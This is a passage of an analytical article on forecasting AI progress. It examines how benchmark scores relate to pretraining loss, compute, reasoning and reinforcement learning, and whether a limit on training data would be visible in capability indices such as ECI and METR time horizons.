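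Tasks that aren't multiple choice can also produce a jump in scores. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens that must all be correct, and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The whole answer is then correct 12 percent of the time. This rises to 36 percent at 95 percent accuracy per token and 82 percent at 99 percent, while the loss per token falls from 0.105 to 0.051 and then to 0.010. At 70 percent accuracy per token, the score is below 0.1 percent, and a forecaster would see no sign of progress in the score for quite a while.

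### Predicting scores directly from compute

These difficulties led many researchers to regard scores as unpredictable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They fitted

−ln Q = A / C^alpha

where Q is the share of correct answers, C is training compute, and A and alpha are constants for each benchmark. (This alpha is not the spectral exponent.) For multiple-choice tests, they first corrected Q for guessing. If random guessing scores 25 percent, for example, a raw score of 70 percent becomes 60 percent. The formula produces an S-shaped curve, much like the example with 20 tokens, where −ln Q is simply 20 times the loss per token.

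The study, by researchers at Apple, includes 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. The main training mixture was 75 percent web text, 15 percent code and 10 percent mathematics. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs that used between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 operations, leaving out scores less than five points above chance. They then predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute.

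| Benchmark | Average error in percentage points | Average error relative to the score |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| LBPP (programming) | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 5.6 | 9.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 2.0 | 4.7% |

The "broken" law of Caballero and colleagues, which has more constants, had an average error of 2.5 points on the same runs. The SciQ result is less impressive than it looks, because the models already scored roughly 93 percent and a prediction was unlikely to be far off.

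Other methods first predict the loss from compute, then the score from the loss. Krajewski and colleagues argue that the errors of the two steps compound, and found that their direct formula extrapolated better. This is encouraging, but a factor of 6.7 in compute is little more than a year of growth if compute increases fivefold annually. They also trained their models with a consistent recipe, which may partly explain why they found more regularity than Lourie and colleagues did.

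Nobody has shown that such a formula can predict which new abilities will appear. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss on OpenAI's scale.

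### Equal losses, different scores

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models provide natural experiments in which the loss stayed almost constant. Anthropic compares the models on its own version of the ECI, the AECI. Both indices use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that this method lets researchers compare models that were given different tests. Epoch AI's scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

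Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added many internal benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores, but the two scores are close for the seven models below. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the losses and AECI scores, and the last column gives Epoch AI's public ECI scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
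| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Similar for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Similar for all three Sonnets | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Similar for all three Sonnets | 140 | 141.6 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by only 0.002, but the AECI score rose by 22 points. For comparison, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 on the public scale. Lorica attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. OpenAI also trained o1 and o3 to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

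A lower loss probably still helped. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o used long reasoning, and GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher with a loss 0.028 lower. But it came out nine months later, so better post-training may explain some of the difference. Ranking GPT-4.5 and o3 by loss gives the wrong order, since GPT-4.5 had the lower loss but scored 12 points lower.

Long reasoning cannot explain all the gains at equal loss, since Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored three points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet without using it. However, that difference is smaller than the uncertainty in Claude 3.6's public score, which is about five points either way. The gain was larger for Claude 3.7, which Epoch AI tested with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning.

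OpenAI's published loss would not reflect any of this reasoning, because it is calculated from the base model's predictions of a fixed text. overfeed.news reports OpenAI's own statement that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity. Similarly, letting a model try a problem several times can raise its score without changing the model or its loss. If each attempt at a programming problem independently has a 10 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65 percent of the time.

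Krajewski and colleagues measured this effect on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. For a given amount of training compute, −ln Q fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts, and it fell faster for models with more training compute. Their formula had an average error of 2.8 points on runs not used to fit it. A forecast based on training compute therefore also needs to specify how many attempts, or how much reasoning, the test will allow.

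### Open-weight models at a fixed loss

The OpenAI and Anthropic examples compare only a few models, and the companies chose when to publish their losses. Ivanov used 19 downloadable reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's loss on texts newer than any of the models' training data and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date.

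The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores. In the formula, scores at a fixed loss rise by 6.9 ECI points a year, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Scores at a fixed loss therefore rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent.

Ivanov concludes that a cap on pretraining loss would at most halve the pace of progress, if the result also holds for the leading closed models, which he says is far from certain. Developers under a cap, like those that run out of text, would have more reason to work on reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so the past rate might underestimate what they could achieve. He left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on his machine. Restricting the data to one laboratory's models could change the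 estimate more than other checks did, but the estimate stayed within the error bars.

The release date in this formula stands for everything that improved apart from the loss, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and perhaps training on material that resembles the benchmarks. Newer models also tend to have lower losses, so it is hard to separate the contributions of release date and loss with only 19 models. Because every model in the sample could already reason at length, the estimate leaves out the jump from ordinary models to reasoning models. OpenAI's rise from GPT-4o to o3, which includes that jump, averaged about 20 points a year on the public index at nearly constant loss, almost three times Ivanov's rate.

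### Why the trends changed at different times

Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score nearly doubled in 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, kept the 17 that set a new record, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. The best-fitting date for the break was April 2024, with a 90 percent interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The 90 percent interval for the speed-up was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

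The estimated date of the break is slightly before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Reasoning models, the obvious explanation, could still be the cause. The fit uses two lines that have to meet, so it cannot represent a sudden jump and may place the break before one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several kinds of curve by how well they predicted later data. Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best on three of four measures. In those fits, reasoning models start with a one-off gain and then improve two to three times as fast as other models.

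The three measures that showed a speed-up are the ECI, the length of the tasks that models can complete, and an index of mathematics tests. All three depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without other tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for these conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably.

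The date of the speed-up also differed between companies. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 speed-up at the frontier was really a speed-up in OpenAI's scores. Anthropic's scores show a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025, which nostalgebraist attributes to the company's later adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning. METR gives more weight to AI systems helping with the research. If nostalgebraist is right, forecasters who treat the two speed-ups as separate, industry-wide accelerations count the same one-time change twice.

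OpenAI's loss began to fall faster around February 2026, as Cotra and Denain found, but METR sees no matching break in the ECI or in its own index, the MCI. The scores are too noisy to rule out a smaller change. In Epoch AI's list, OpenAI's best score rose by 6.2 points in the six months before GPT-5.3 Codex came out in February 2026, and by 5.5 points in the eleven weeks after. The pace appears to have doubled, but each score is uncertain by about three points.

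METR offered a possible explanation in a note published on 5 December 2026, which Techkoll describes. Models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so a model with a much better loss may gain less from long reasoning than an earlier one did. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note has had less review than its usual reports.

Suppose that model X solves 60 percent of a benchmark's problems with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and gains 5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in tokens, while model Y starts at 50 percent and gains 10 points each time. At 100,000 tokens both solve 70 percent, so a test that allows that much reasoning does not show X's advantage at 1,000 tokens. Testers could check METR's hypothesis by scoring every model at several fixed token limits.

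Changes to the index can also shift a trend. Anthropic estimated the AECI score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 11 evaluations rather than the previous 25. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that the scores of earlier models in the new chart had also changed slightly. A single model's score can also give a misleading picture of the trend. The line through Anthropic's earlier leading models rose by about 13.6 points a year. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line, but Claude Opus 4.7, a later release, was only 1.0 point above it.

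### Tests that run out of hard questions

A flat score can also hide progress. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it well, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 41 percent on METR's tasks and had a time horizon of 9 minutes, with an interval of 4 to 18 minutes. A year later, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75 percent. Its estimated time horizon was 4.8 hours, but the interval ran from 1.8 to 20 hours because few of the tasks were long enough to show where it would start to fail.

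The problem has become more pressing since then. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. OpenAI's loss was also falling, so if the average score on a fixed set of tasks had levelled off near 100 percent, a forecaster could have mistaken a lack of harder tasks for a lack of progress.

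Even when a benchmark has enough hard tasks, gains shrink as scores approach 100 percent. Under the formula of Krajewski and colleagues, if each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, four such increases raise a score of 50 percent to 71, 84, 92 and then 96 percent. A forecaster who plots −ln Q instead of the raw score against compute on logarithmic axes sees a straight line. This method fails if some questions have wrong or ambiguous answers, because the score then levels off below 100 percent. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of the formula with a lower ceiling for such tests.

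Combined indices can postpone the problem by adding harder tests, but their scale is less firmly defined than that of a loss. As with IQ points, modelling assumptions determine the distance between scores, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not represent as much progress as one from 150 to 160.

### Looking for a data limit in the scores

Krajewski and colleagues' main formula can't show a data limit, because all the models they fitted it to had 20 training tokens per parameter. Data always grew along with compute. They also fitted a version that treats the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D separately:

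−ln Q = A/N^a + B/D^b

The formula for −ln Q resembles the Chinchilla formula without the constant term for irreducible loss, and its average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points. If the data stop growing, the data term B/D^b stays fixed and the score approaches a ceiling below 100 percent as the model grows. The next table shows an invented example in which model size and data contribute equally to −ln Q at the start. When both grow together, a tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q. In the last column, the data stop growing after the first tenfold increase.

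| Compute | Score if data keep growing | Score if data stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 71% | 71% |
| 100 | 84% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 84% |

With ten times more compute after the data run out, the difference is less than four points, which is smaller than the average error on GSM8K. With a hundred times more, it is over eight points, and a forecaster would probably notice it but still not know the cause. The score would also level off at 84 percent if the answer key were wrong on 16 percent of the questions. Results on several independent tests would help identify the cause, since a faulty key affects only one test, while a shortage of training text should affect many.

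Reinforcement learning makes even this comparison unreliable, because it can raise the score while the pretraining data stay fixed. Its tasks and automatic checks provide training signal that a count of web text does not include. For example, between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 and the public ECI rose by about 7 points. GPT-5.2 scored 26 points higher than GPT-4, so a forecaster who applied the same ratio would have inferred a loss of about 0.62, when the actual loss was still about 0.91. The early scores are uncertain by about ten points, but any reasonable ratio would still have predicted a lower loss.

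Many forecasts do not include any quantity that could reveal a shortage of training text. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* describes a comparison of six methods for forecasting benchmark scores, tested on 38 language models. For its forecasts of AI agents, Apollo Research used a method that predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating. The Elo rating reflects how often people prefer the model's answers to another model's. This method can work well as long as better post-training makes up for any shortage of text, but neither the release date nor the rating indicates how much text a model had for training.

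Ivanov's estimate gives a rough idea of how long a plateau in pretraining could stay hidden. If the loss of open-weight models stopped falling and their other improvements continued at the past rate, the best ECI score would grow by about 6.9 points a year instead of 13.3. After six months it would be about 3 points below the old trend, which is within the usual uncertainty of a single score. After a year it would be more than 6 points below, and forecasters would probably notice. If developers responded to the shortage by moving compute into reinforcement learning, forecasters would take longer to notice, and the trend might not slow at all.

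Outsiders can get better evidence by testing base models before reinforcement learning, with a fixed number of attempts and no long reasoning. For open-weight models, they can also measure the loss directly, as Ivanov did. The leading companies rarely release their base models, so forecasters tracking them must rely on published losses or on tests where reinforcement learning has had little effect. WeirdML may have been such a test for a time, but developers can start training for any benchmark that becomes well known.
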